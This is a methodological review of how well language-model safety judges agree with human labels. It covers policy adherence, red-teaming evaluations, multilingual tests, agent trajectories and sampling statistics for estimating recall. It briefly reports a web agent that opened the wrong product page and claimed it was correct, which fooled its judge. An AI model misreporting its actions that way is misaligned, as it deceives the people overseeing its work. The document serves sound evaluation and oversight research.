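*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that judges were less reliable on safety problems in advice about regulated subjects, such as finance, than on overt harm such as violence. Missing warnings could be one reason, but the study did not isolate a cause.

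Human reviewers can miss omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians checked AI-written messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. They caught objective errors at about the same rate, so the gap between detecting missing content and detecting false content may be specific to language models.

### Rules that differ from the judge's training

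Sometimes a judge interprets a response correctly but applies a different standard from the one in its prompt. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for judging against a supplied policy, describes guard models as largely limited to predefined risk categories. This limitation may explain some of the misses on C-SafeQA.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, change their labels when the policy changes. In the main test, the judges labelled 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any version of the policy.

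They wrote two altered policies. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On average, the judges changed about 5% of their labels when more than 15% should have changed. The judges were also about as accurate on the original policy when the prompt didn't include it. This suggests that they were relying on a standard they already had, which happened to agree with the policy.

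The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't concern an ordinary safety topic. In a control test, a policy defined only mentions of ball sports as unsafe, and most of the judges labelled more than 95% of the sports examples correctly. When the researchers kept the altered safety policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges changed their classifications more than twice as often.

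This controlled comparison shows that the safety framing itself made the judges less likely to follow the altered policies. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to safety training. This explanation is likely, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training.

The evidence is weaker for judging responses. The table shows the average of recall and specificity across the judges on the multilingual set. An average of 50% is no better than guessing.

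| Policy | Requests, "safe" or "unsafe" | Requests, "1" or "2" | Responses, "safe" or "unsafe" | Responses, "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 68% | 73% | 71% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 58% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe | 54% | 56% | 68% | 49% |

Changing the policy reduced the judges' accuracy much less on responses than on requests. Neutral labels did not help on this set of responses, and under the strictest policy they reduced performance to chance. On two other sets of responses, they improved accuracy under both altered policies. Evaluators should therefore test neutral labels before relying on them.

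Judges also differed in how readily they adapted, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most adaptable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. The more adaptable judges were not reliably more accurate, so evaluators can't use a judge's score on a standard benchmark to predict whether it will follow an unusual policy.

Judges can be too sensitive to a policy's wording and not sensitive enough to its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek judge that labelled an agent's actions as safe in all three runs. The judge gave the same label when the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice, but switched to "unsafe" for another version with the same meaning. This is a single case, but it agrees with Zhang's finding that small changes in wording can alter a measured rate of harmful responses.

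A judge that applies a fixed standard raises false alarms when the policy is more permissive than its training, and misses violations when the policy is stricter. Suppose the developer in the running example adds a rule that turns 50 of the 900 safe responses into violations, and the judge flags only 17 of them. It now catches 84 of 150 violations, so its recall falls from 67% to 56%. If it still flags the same 4 safe responses, its precision is 95%, slightly higher than before. People who checked only the flagged responses would not see that the judge missed most violations of the new rule.

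## Do a judge's measured error rates hold for new models, topics and languages?

A judge's measured error rates often don't hold for new models, topics and languages. Its recall is an average over the violations in one test set, so it can change when the mix of violations changes. Suppose half of the 100 violations in the running example are plain instructions, and the judge catches 47 of those 50 (94%). The other half are harder cases, such as partial help after a warning, and it catches 20 of those 50 (40%). Together these give the recall of 67%. On a model that produced only the harder kind, the same judge would have a recall of 40%.

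A distribution shift is a difference between the responses a judge was tested on and those it is used on. Some shifts change only how common violations are. These change the judge's precision but not its recall, and an evaluator who knows the new prevalence can predict the new precision.

The effect of a shift in the kinds of response is harder to predict because the shift changes recall and specificity themselves. Models differ a good deal in how they respond. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 refused C-SafeQA queries much more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, and judges' recall on C-SafeQA varied with the form of the response.

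Even modifying a single system can change a judge's error rates. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study of an office assistant, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe replies when the assistant had no memory of past emails and 16.5% when it did. Memory raised the violation rate by 11 percentage points (from 9.7% to 20.7%) according to the human annotator's labels, but by 20 points (from 13.3% to 33.6%) according to the judge's.

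The policy text can also change between testing and use. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as version numbers, reversed 2.5% to 10.5% of the labels, depending on the judge. Most reversals went from safe to unsafe.

### Near-chance accuracy in red teaming

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) makes the strongest claim about distribution shift, concluding that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip when evaluators use them to measure how well models resist attacks.

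The researchers chose 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. They used five methods to elicit harmful responses. The simplest sent the original request repeatedly, while the others altered it automatically. Some of these others made many attempts or used a judge's scores as feedback.

People then labelled 6,642 responses on a five-level scale, with level 3 and above counting as harmful.

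| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model refuses and explains why |
| 2 | The model seems to engage but redirects the user or avoids complying |
| 3 | The model gives some relevant help, with major caveats or gaps |
| 4 | The model mostly complies, with doubts, disclaimers or a fictional framing |
| 5 | The model complies fully |

The researchers labelled 2,370 of the responses, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a response was harmful.

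People rated 1,437 responses (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. The paper's text swaps the two percentages, which makes it look as if most responses were harmful.

To compare judges, the researchers drew a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and method. The judges, which included Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, labelled about 51% to 59% of the subset correctly, while guessing would give 50%. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In Gao's test, the same classifier had correctly labelled 90% of responses.

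A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the judges, had an area under the ROC curve of between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, depending on how they were elicited. Random guessing would give 0.5.

#### Why the sample was unusually hard

The abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* contrasts these results with the high agreement between judges and people in earlier work. But people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because the researchers did not want to spend their budget on obvious refusals. The sample therefore left out the easy cases, and every harmless response in it was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

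An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 10,000 responses: 1,000 violations, 8,400 clear refusals and 600 safe responses that look harmful. One judge flags 500 of the violations and 500 of the safe responses that look harmful. A second judge flags 80% of the violations, 70% of the safe responses that look harmful and no clear refusals. Of the 1,000 responses the first judge flagged, the second correctly labels 400 violations and 150 safe responses, an accuracy of 55%. On all 10,000 responses, its recall is 80% and its specificity is 95%.

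Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the study can't show how accurate the judges would be on everything the models wrote, how many violations StrongREJECT missed, or whether the other judges would have caught them.

Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement too. The labellers counted partial help as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work.

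#### What the study does establish

StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 responses, but people judged only 22% of them harmful, so its precision on these responses was 22%. This is strong evidence that most flags in red teaming can be false alarms.

The problem is worse for methods that make many attempts. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators often count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.4% of safe responses, as in the running example, and its errors are independent. Even if every response is safe, the judge has a 33% chance of flagging at least one in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 1,000.

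The study also shows that the other judges were poor at separating StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms. Their accuracy depended on the combination of model and elicitation method, so one adjustment per method could not have corrected the results.

Accuracy also varied by request. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70%. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A test on new responses would show how much of the gain remains.

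### Violence and regulated advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, published in May 2026, tests language-model judges across topics and languages. It uses 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as whether someone qualifies for a credit card, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. GPT-4o mini answered them all in English. Google Translate then translated the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

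Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works with more than two labellers.

The six judges' agreement on whether a response was safe, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across languages for violence and related topics. For regulated advice, alpha was slightly below 0 in every language. Pairs of judges gave the same label about 90% of the time on violence and 74% to 79% of the time on regulated advice.

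The next table shows how consistently each judge labelled the same response across the six languages. The percentages are raw agreement.

| Judge | Advice: alpha | Advice: same label | Violence: alpha | Violence: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 87% | 0.80 | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | Undefined | 100% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 80% | 0.76 | 94% |
| Command A | 0.09 | 99% | 0.37 | 95% |
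| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 98% | 0.79 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 99% | 0.75 | 95% |

The judges were more consistent on violence than on advice when measured by alpha. But four of the six were more consistent on advice when measured by raw agreement, because they gave almost every advice response the same label. Alpha is low when almost all labels are the same, for the same reason that kappa is low when violations are rare. The evidence that judges are less reliable on advice therefore comes mainly from their disagreements with one another.

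The violence results may also overstate how well the judges perform. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violence requests or gave standard disclaimers, so the judges were largely agreeing about refusals. The study provides less evidence about whether they would agree on a response that gave violent instructions.

#### Consistency is not accuracy

None of these figures measures recall, because the study has no human reference labels. GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own answers, gave every advice response the same safety label in all six languages. Its labels were therefore perfectly consistent but could not distinguish one response from another.

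A judge that disagrees with the others may be the one following the policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice responses unsafe because it classed such advice as unsafe for a language model to give, and the other judges mostly disagreed. But the prompt listed advice in regulated areas, where bad guidance could have negative consequences, as an example of unsafe content. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have applied that example more literally than the others.

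In one example, GPT-4o mini predicted that a loan applicant's credit score was between 700 and 750, without an explanation or a disclaimer. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi label. The inconsistency revealed an error in the English label, although an evaluator would probably have trusted the judge most in English.

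### Comparisons with human labels in other languages

Government AI safety institutes and related offices have run two joint tests that compare judges with people in several languages. The first, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covered ordinary responses from two models in ten languages. The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was 5% or less in four languages, including English and Swahili.

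These differences don't simply follow how much training text is available in each language, since Japanese had the highest rate and Swahili one of the lowest. The tests also differed, and the Cantonese test, for example, left out attempts to override a model's instructions, the category that caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation may come from differences between individual annotators.

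Disagreements most often involved responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as enough. One response explained how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair while advising the user to consult a lawyer. The judge labelled it acceptable, but the annotator did not.

The second test covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two judges assessed whether agents safely handled tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. On fraud, the better judge disagreed with people on 12% of English runs and 34% of Mandarin runs. On leaks of sensitive information, its disagreement rose from 20% to 52%.

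Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators but were stricter in Mandarin, so correcting the Mandarin results for leniency would have made them less accurate. The true disagreement could be higher than measured because the annotators could see the judges' labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Evidence from South Asian languages is mixed, but a judge worked well outside English on at least one benchmark. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi between its judge's and human annotators' safe-or-unsafe labels. In a check of 400 responses for *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o missed 33 violations, including caste stereotypes and medical misinformation, and raised 15 false alarms. The two benchmarks used different requests and policies, so their results don't show that one language is harder than another.

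### Why one agent's error rates may not apply to another

On the Swahili fraud tasks in Seah and colleagues' study, the better judge disagreed with people on 19.5% of one agent's runs and 40.3% of the other's, although both agents were given the same tasks. The second agent's runs were harder to classify because it often asked for more information instead of clearly refusing or complying.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) attributes this kind of difference to trajectory-dependent error. A trajectory is the record of an agent's actions, tool calls and outputs. A judge that makes more mistakes on long trajectories, for example, will have a higher error rate for an agent that produces more of them, even if the judge treats identical trajectories the same way regardless of which agent produced them.

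In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label whether web agents completed their tasks, so the positive class is success rather than a violation. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. This does not prove that length causes the errors, since longer tasks may be harder to judge for other reasons.

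Such differences can defeat a common correction, which uses a judge's recall and specificity to estimate the true rate from the raw rate. If the evaluator measured those two figures on one agent and applies them to another, the corrected rate will be wrong by:

error = [true rate × (new recall − tested recall) + (1 − true rate) × (tested specificity − new specificity)] / (tested recall + tested specificity − 1)

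The corrected rate is too low if the judge catches a smaller share of the new agent's violations, and too high if it raises more false alarms. The two effects can cancel out, but an evaluator has no reason to expect that.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents in a setting where the judge's errors depended on the agent's trajectory. For the worst-affected agent, the corrected success rate was off by an average of 24.5 percentage points. The correction's 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The simulation included these errors by design, so it shows how large the problem can become, not what usually happens.

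### How unequal recall reverses a ranking

Suppose an evaluator compares the model in the running example, now called Model A, with Model B, which produces 120 violations in 1,000 responses. Model B is less safe, and most of its violations are the harder kind. The judge still catches 94% of plain violations and 40% of harder ones, and it wrongly flags about 4 safe responses from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
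|---|---|---|
| Plain violations (caught) | 50 (47) | 20 (19) |
| Harder violations (caught) | 50 (20) | 100 (40) |
| False alarms | 4 | 4 |
| Recall | 67% | 49% |
| True violation rate | 10% | 12% |
| Raw violation rate | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The raw rate wrongly makes Model B look safer. Correcting both rates with the recall and specificity measured on Model A makes the error larger, giving 10% for Model A and about 8.8% for Model B. The correction assumes that the judge caught 67% of Model B's violations, but it caught 49%.

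With these recalls, and ignoring the small difference in false alarms, Model B would look safer if its true rate were between 10% and about 13.6%. Above that, the judge would rank the models correctly. A large difference in raw rates is therefore more reliable than a small one, but how large it has to be depends on how much the judge's recall differs between the models.

Reversals also occur in real evaluations. In a study by Lù and colleagues, experts found that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of one set of web tasks and one based on Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge ranked the two agents in the opposite order, with success rates of 50.0% and 52.6%. The judge sometimes accepted an agent's own account of what it had done. In one case, the Qwen agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim.

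Seah and colleagues report a similar case on about 25 English tasks from ordinary users. People passed one agent on 68% of the tasks and the other on 28%, while a judge passed them on 68% and 72%. The judge put the second agent ahead by only a single task, so its main mistake was to miss the large gap that people found. People also failed agents for technical problems, so the gap did not reflect safety alone.

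In one comparison of attack methods, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision for that method. The method with the highest reported rate had the lowest adjusted rate. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add missed violations, so the adjusted rates may be too low by different amounts for different methods.

Some evidence suggests that model rankings are fairly robust to judge errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark covering several countries, randomly changed its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, at the error rates found in human checks and at higher rates. The resulting model rankings had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the originals. But random changes affect all models in much the same way, and the paper acknowledges that the test does not rule out systematic errors. Systematic errors cause the reversed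 ranking of Models A and B.

#### What an evaluator can still conclude

The most dependable solution is to have people label a random sample of the new agent's trajectories. In the four-agent simulation by Ameur and colleagues, estimates that combined such a sample with the judge's labels had an average error of less than 0.3 percentage points for every agent. This works even if the judge's errors depend on the trajectory, because the sample measures those errors on the new agent. The human labels must be accurate.

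Another option is to measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of trajectory, but this takes many labels. The researchers divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five successes and five failures in each. With 600 labelled trajectories, the kinds that had enough of both covered 21% of the new agents' trajectories. With 4,800, they covered 80%.

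If some kinds of trajectory have no labels, an evaluator can report a range for the agent's success rate. In one simulated example, nobody had tested the judge on the kinds that made up 20% of an agent's trajectories. The agent might have succeeded in none or all of these, so its overall success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. An estimate that assumed the judge's error rates on short trajectories also held for the others was 43.1%, below the range.

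Success-rate ranges can still support a ranking if they don't overlap. This agent must be worse than one with a success rate of at least 70%, but it could be better or worse than one at 60%.

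## Which responses should people label, and how exact is the result?

The responses people label determine which of a judge's error rates an evaluator can estimate. How exact the estimates are depends mainly on how many violations those responses include, especially ones the judge missed. The table compares the main ways to choose responses for labeling.

| Responses that people label | What the labels can estimate | Main weakness |
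|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses only | Precision | No information about missed violations |
| A random sample of all responses | Precision, recall, specificity and prevalence | Contains few violations if they are rare |
| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged responses | The same, after reweighting | Recall depends on a handful of misses |
| A sample weighted towards suspicious responses | The same, after reweighting | Each unsuspected miss has a large effect |
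| Cases on which several judges disagree | How judges do on hard cases | No overall rates without known selection chances |
| Responses with planted violations | Recall on the planted kinds | Real violations may be harder to spot |

The worked examples below scale the running example up to 10,000 responses, of which the judge flags 710 and leaves 9,290 unflagged.

### Why checking only the flags cannot measure recall

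Checking the 710 flagged responses gives the judge's precision, but not the number of violations it missed among the 9,290 unflagged responses. Recall calculated from the flagged responses alone would always be 100%, because the judge caught every violation among them.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients who have tested positive on a cheaper one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme. Patients have a scan, and some then have a biopsy, which settles whether they have cancer.

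| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan had detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales the biopsy results from each group up to the group's full size. The corrected total is about 117 cancers, of which the scan detected 67, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%. The scan is poor at detecting cancer but good at giving normal results to people without it, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

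According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. In AI safety, *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not measure StrongREJECT's recall because people labelled only the responses StrongREJECT had flagged.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. Reviewers checking a judge can meet the equivalent assumption by choosing unflagged responses at random. If they pick the ones that look suspicious, scaling up their results will overestimate the number of misses and make recall look too low.

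Both groups also need the same standard of checking. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both recall and specificity look too high. A safety team would make this mistake if it sent flagged responses to experts and unflagged ones to less careful reviewers, who would overlook some of the judge's misses.

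People can find out which of two judges has the higher recall on the same set of responses by labeling only the responses the judges flagged. If they confirm 667 violations among one judge's flags and 800 among the other's, the second judge's recall is 1.2 times the first's, whatever the total number of violations. The two recalls would be 67% and 80% if the set contained 1,000 violations, or 33% and 40% if it contained 2,000.

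### A random sample and its confidence interval

In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection, so an evaluator can calculate all the measures directly from the counts. Suppose people label 300 responses and find 30 violations. The judge flagged 21 of the 300 responses, and 20 of those were violations. Its precision is 95% (20 of 21) and its recall is 67% (20 of 30).

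A different sample of 300 would have given somewhat different figures. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, shows how much they could plausibly vary. For an observed proportion p among n cases, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The sample size for recall is the 30 violations, not the 300 labelled responses. The interval is 49% to 81%, so the judge might miss anywhere from about a fifth to half of all violations. The sample size for precision is the 21 flags, and the interval is 77% to 99%.

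Many textbooks give a simpler interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly in small samples when p is close to 0% or 100%. For this precision figure it would run from 86% to 104%, although precision cannot exceed 100%.

Random sampling requires many labels when violations are rare. If 1% of responses were violations, 300 labeled responses would include about three. A judge that caught two of the three would again have a measured recall of 67%, but the interval would run from 21% to 94%. The evaluator would need to label about 3,000 responses to expect 30 violations.

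The selection of a random sample doesn't depend on any judge, so the evaluator can reuse the labels to test another judge, a new prompt or a different threshold.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately

An evaluator can instead choose how many flagged and how many unflagged responses people will label. Suppose people label 100 of the 710 flagged responses and find 94 violations, then label 200 of the 9,290 unflagged responses and find 7.

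It would be a mistake to combine the two samples and calculate recall as 94 / (94 + 7), or 93%. People labelled one in 7 of the flagged responses but only one in 46 of the unflagged ones, so each miss they found represents many more violations than each correct flag. Reweighting scales each sample up to the size of its group:

violations among flagged responses ≈ 710 × 94/100 ≈ 667

violations among unflagged responses ≈ 9,290 × 7/200 ≈ 325

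recall ≈ 667 / (667 + 325) ≈ 67%

The Wilson interval for the 7 violations in the unflagged sample of 200 is 1.7% to 7.0%, or between about 158 and 655 missed violations among the 9,290 unflagged responses. Recall would be 81% with 158 misses and 50% with 655.

This range leaves out the uncertainty in the flagged sample, which is comparatively small. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, recommends a method that includes both sources of uncertainty. Webber studied searches for legal documents, where the retrieved documents correspond to the responses a judge flags. The method uses each sample to simulate plausible numbers of relevant documents in its group, calculates recall from each pair of numbers, and takes the middle 95% of the results. In this example, it gives roughly 52% to 82%, close to the simpler range.

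Webber also found that the reweighted estimate can be too high on average. In one scenario with 100 labels in each group, the estimates averaged 31% when true recall was 25%. This happens because samples that by chance contain too few misses raise the estimate more than samples with too many lower it.

Labeling more unflagged responses narrows the range, but slowly. The share of violations in the unflagged sample stays at 3.5% throughout the next table.

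| Unflagged responses labelled | Violations found | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 | 50% to 81% |
| 400 | 14 | 55% to 77% |
| 1,000 | 35 | 60% to 74% |

With the same total of 300 labels, separate sampling measures recall about as exactly as the simple random sample did. It measures precision better, with an interval of 88% to 97%, because people labelled 100 flagged responses instead of 21. An evaluator who cares mainly about recall should therefore use most of the labels on unflagged responses. Even so, labelling 286 unflagged responses and 14 flagged ones would narrow the interval for recall only to about 53% to 79%.

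#### When the sample contains few misses or none

Suppose people had found no violations among the 200 unflagged responses they labeled. Estimated recall would be 100%, but the judge could still have missed violations among the rest. If a share p of the unflagged responses are violations, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 200 labels, 3/n is 1.5%, which is about 139 of the 9,290 unflagged responses, so recall could be as low as 83%.

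Small samples are the most likely to produce this flattering result. In the running example, about 3.5% of unflagged responses are violations. A sample of 20 would include none of them nearly half the time, while a sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one. As Webber points out, people who evaluate their own system and report only the estimate therefore have an incentive to label fewer responses.

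Cronin and Vickers describe a case of this in a 2004 study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer. Of the 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination. None of the examined women who had tested negative had the disease, so the study reported a corrected recall of 100%, with no confidence interval. If one of these women had had the disease, the corrected recall would have been 70%.

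When people find only a few misses, a single label can change the result noticeably. In the cancer screening example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise corrected recall from 77% to 87%. In a study of heart scans with 32 known misses, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed corrected recall only from 65% to 68% or 62%. The number of misses in the sample matters more than the size of the study. In one simulation by Cronin and Vickers, a study of 5,000 patients that verified only a tenth of them measured the area under the ROC curve about as exactly as a fully verified study of 100.

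In an example closer to safety judging, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*) used a list of phrases and an automatic moderation classifier to search 1.5 million user messages for hostility, coercion and similar behaviour towards chatbots. A language model checked several hundred of the flagged messages, but an author checked only 29 messages that neither method had flagged. Four of the 29 contained mistreatment (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%).

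About 95% of all messages were unflagged. If the rate of four in 29 (13.8%) held for all of them, the detectors would have caught at most 27% of the mistreatment. Even at the low end of the interval, they would have caught less than half. This is a rough indication at best, because the 29 messages were the first in a longer list and all came from one part of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated precision well but not recall.

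### Directing labels towards suspicious responses

Most unflagged responses are safe, so people who label a random sample of them spend most of their time confirming this. An evaluator can instead give suspicious responses a higher chance of selection and then correct the estimate for the unequal chances.

Pinterest uses this approach to measure how often its users see content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which the company had run daily for more than a year. The chance that an item enters the day's sample depends on its number of views and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models:

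weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The settings ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε gives an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. When calculating the violation rate, Pinterest divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection. A risky item that was ten times as likely to be sampled as another item therefore counts a tenth as much. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate stays unbiased but its confidence interval tends to widen.

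A judge's own scores can serve the same purpose. Suppose an evaluator in the running example splits the 9,290 unflagged responses into two groups, the 1,000 with the highest scores and the other 8,290, and has people label 100 from each. Each labelled response then represents 10 responses in the first group and about 83 in the second.

Suppose people find 20 violations in the first group and 2 in the second. The estimate is then 200 + 166 = 366 misses, for a recall of 65%. If they found none in the second group, it would be 200 misses, for a recall of 77%. Using the scores, people find three times as many misses as in the earlier sample of 200, but two low-scoring violations still lower the recall estimate by 12 percentage points. Weighted sampling therefore helps less when a judge confidently labels violations as safe.

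Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size, which shows how much precision unequal weights cost. With a for each labelled item's weight in the estimate, the formula is:

effective sample size = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

For the 200 labels in this example, the result is about 124. This figure is incomplete on its own because it accounts for the drawback of unequal weights but not the benefit of finding more violations.

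The reweighting corrects only for how Pinterest chooses items, not for wrong labels. A language model does most of the labelling, so Pinterest also has people check a random subset of each day's sample.

#### Choosing cases on which judges disagree

People can also find mistakes quickly by labelling responses on which judges disagree, since at least one judge must be wrong. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) chose 240 responses to jailbreaks to include many disagreements and a balance of successful and failed attacks. Two of the authors labelled the responses and settled their differences, which left 74 safe, 58 harmful and 108 ambiguous or partly compliant.

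On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%), Llama Guard 102 times (77%) and the HarmBench classifier 88 times (67%). These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy on a random sample of responses, since disagreements are harder than average. Leaving out the ambiguous responses, however, makes the judges look more accurate. Park and colleagues warn that the proportions in their audit are not attack success rates.

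An evaluator could estimate overall rates from such a sample by recording each response's chance of selection and making sure it was never zero. Labelling only the responses that judges disagree on breaks the second condition, because violations that every judge missed would never be selected, and reweighting cannot recover them.

### Whether the sample resembles the rest

Reweighting also assumes that the labelled responses resemble the unlabelled ones in their group. An evaluator can partly check this by comparing the two sets on a feature known for both.

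Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) showed the value of such a check in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and used a Gemma 3 judge to label refusals. Three people reviewed 500 responses the judge had labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. Typically, these responses included a disclaimer about having no specific data, followed by an estimate.

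The questions were harmless, so these answers were not violations. But safety evaluators often count a refusal as safe, so a judge that made the same mistake on harmful requests would miss violations.

The researchers also wrote simple rules to detect refusals that contained answers. The rules flagged 27.6% of the 500 sampled responses, close to the human figure, but 36.5% of all 218,901 refusals. A simple random sample of 500 is very unlikely to differ this much by chance, so the sample probably contained too few responses from the models that most often hedged and then answered.

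Reweighting gives a better estimate for the full set. People found answers in 89% of the responses the rules had picked out and in 3.6% of the others. If those rates held for all the refusals, about 35% would contain answers, rather than 27%.

The audit covers only the responses that the judge labelled as refusals. It shows how often that label was wrong, but not how many real refusals the judge labelled as answers, so it can't be used to calculate the judge's recall for refusals.

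Taking the first rows of a file is a common cause of unrepresentative samples. Zeng and colleagues found that the first 22 rows of one of their validation files contained more true positives than chance could easily explain (p = 0.005). Shuffling the file before choosing the rows would have avoided this.

### What annotators should not see

Annotators should not see the judge's labels, which could influence their own. In the audit by Zahraei and colleagues, the three annotators could not see the judge's reasoning, but they knew that it had labelled every response a refusal, and they were asked whether they disagreed. They agreed with one another almost perfectly (kappa 0.976), so most cases were probably clear. But their agreement does not show whether the label influenced all three in the same way.

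Even if the judge's label is hidden, annotators can soon guess it when they receive all the flagged responses in one batch and all the unflagged ones in another. In the running example, 94% of the first batch and 3.5% of the second would be violations. Annotators who come to expect safe responses may read the second batch less carefully and overlook the few violations the judge missed, which the recall estimate depends on. An evaluator can prevent this by mixing the two samples in random order and hiding which model wrote each response.

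### Several responses to the same request

The Wilson interval assumes that labelled responses are independent. Safety datasets often break this assumption because they contain several responses to the same request or to slight variations of it. A judge that misses one violation will probably miss others like it.

Suppose the 30 violations in the random sample came from six requests, five from each, and the judge caught all five for four of the requests and none for the other two. The sample would then have tested the judge on only six separate cases. Recall would still be 67%, but the interval would widen from 49%–81% to 30%–90%.

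In practice, the errors on one request are usually related but not identical. Statisticians summarise the loss of information with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of violations per request, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the same request. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 30 violations then give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the interval is 37% to 87%.

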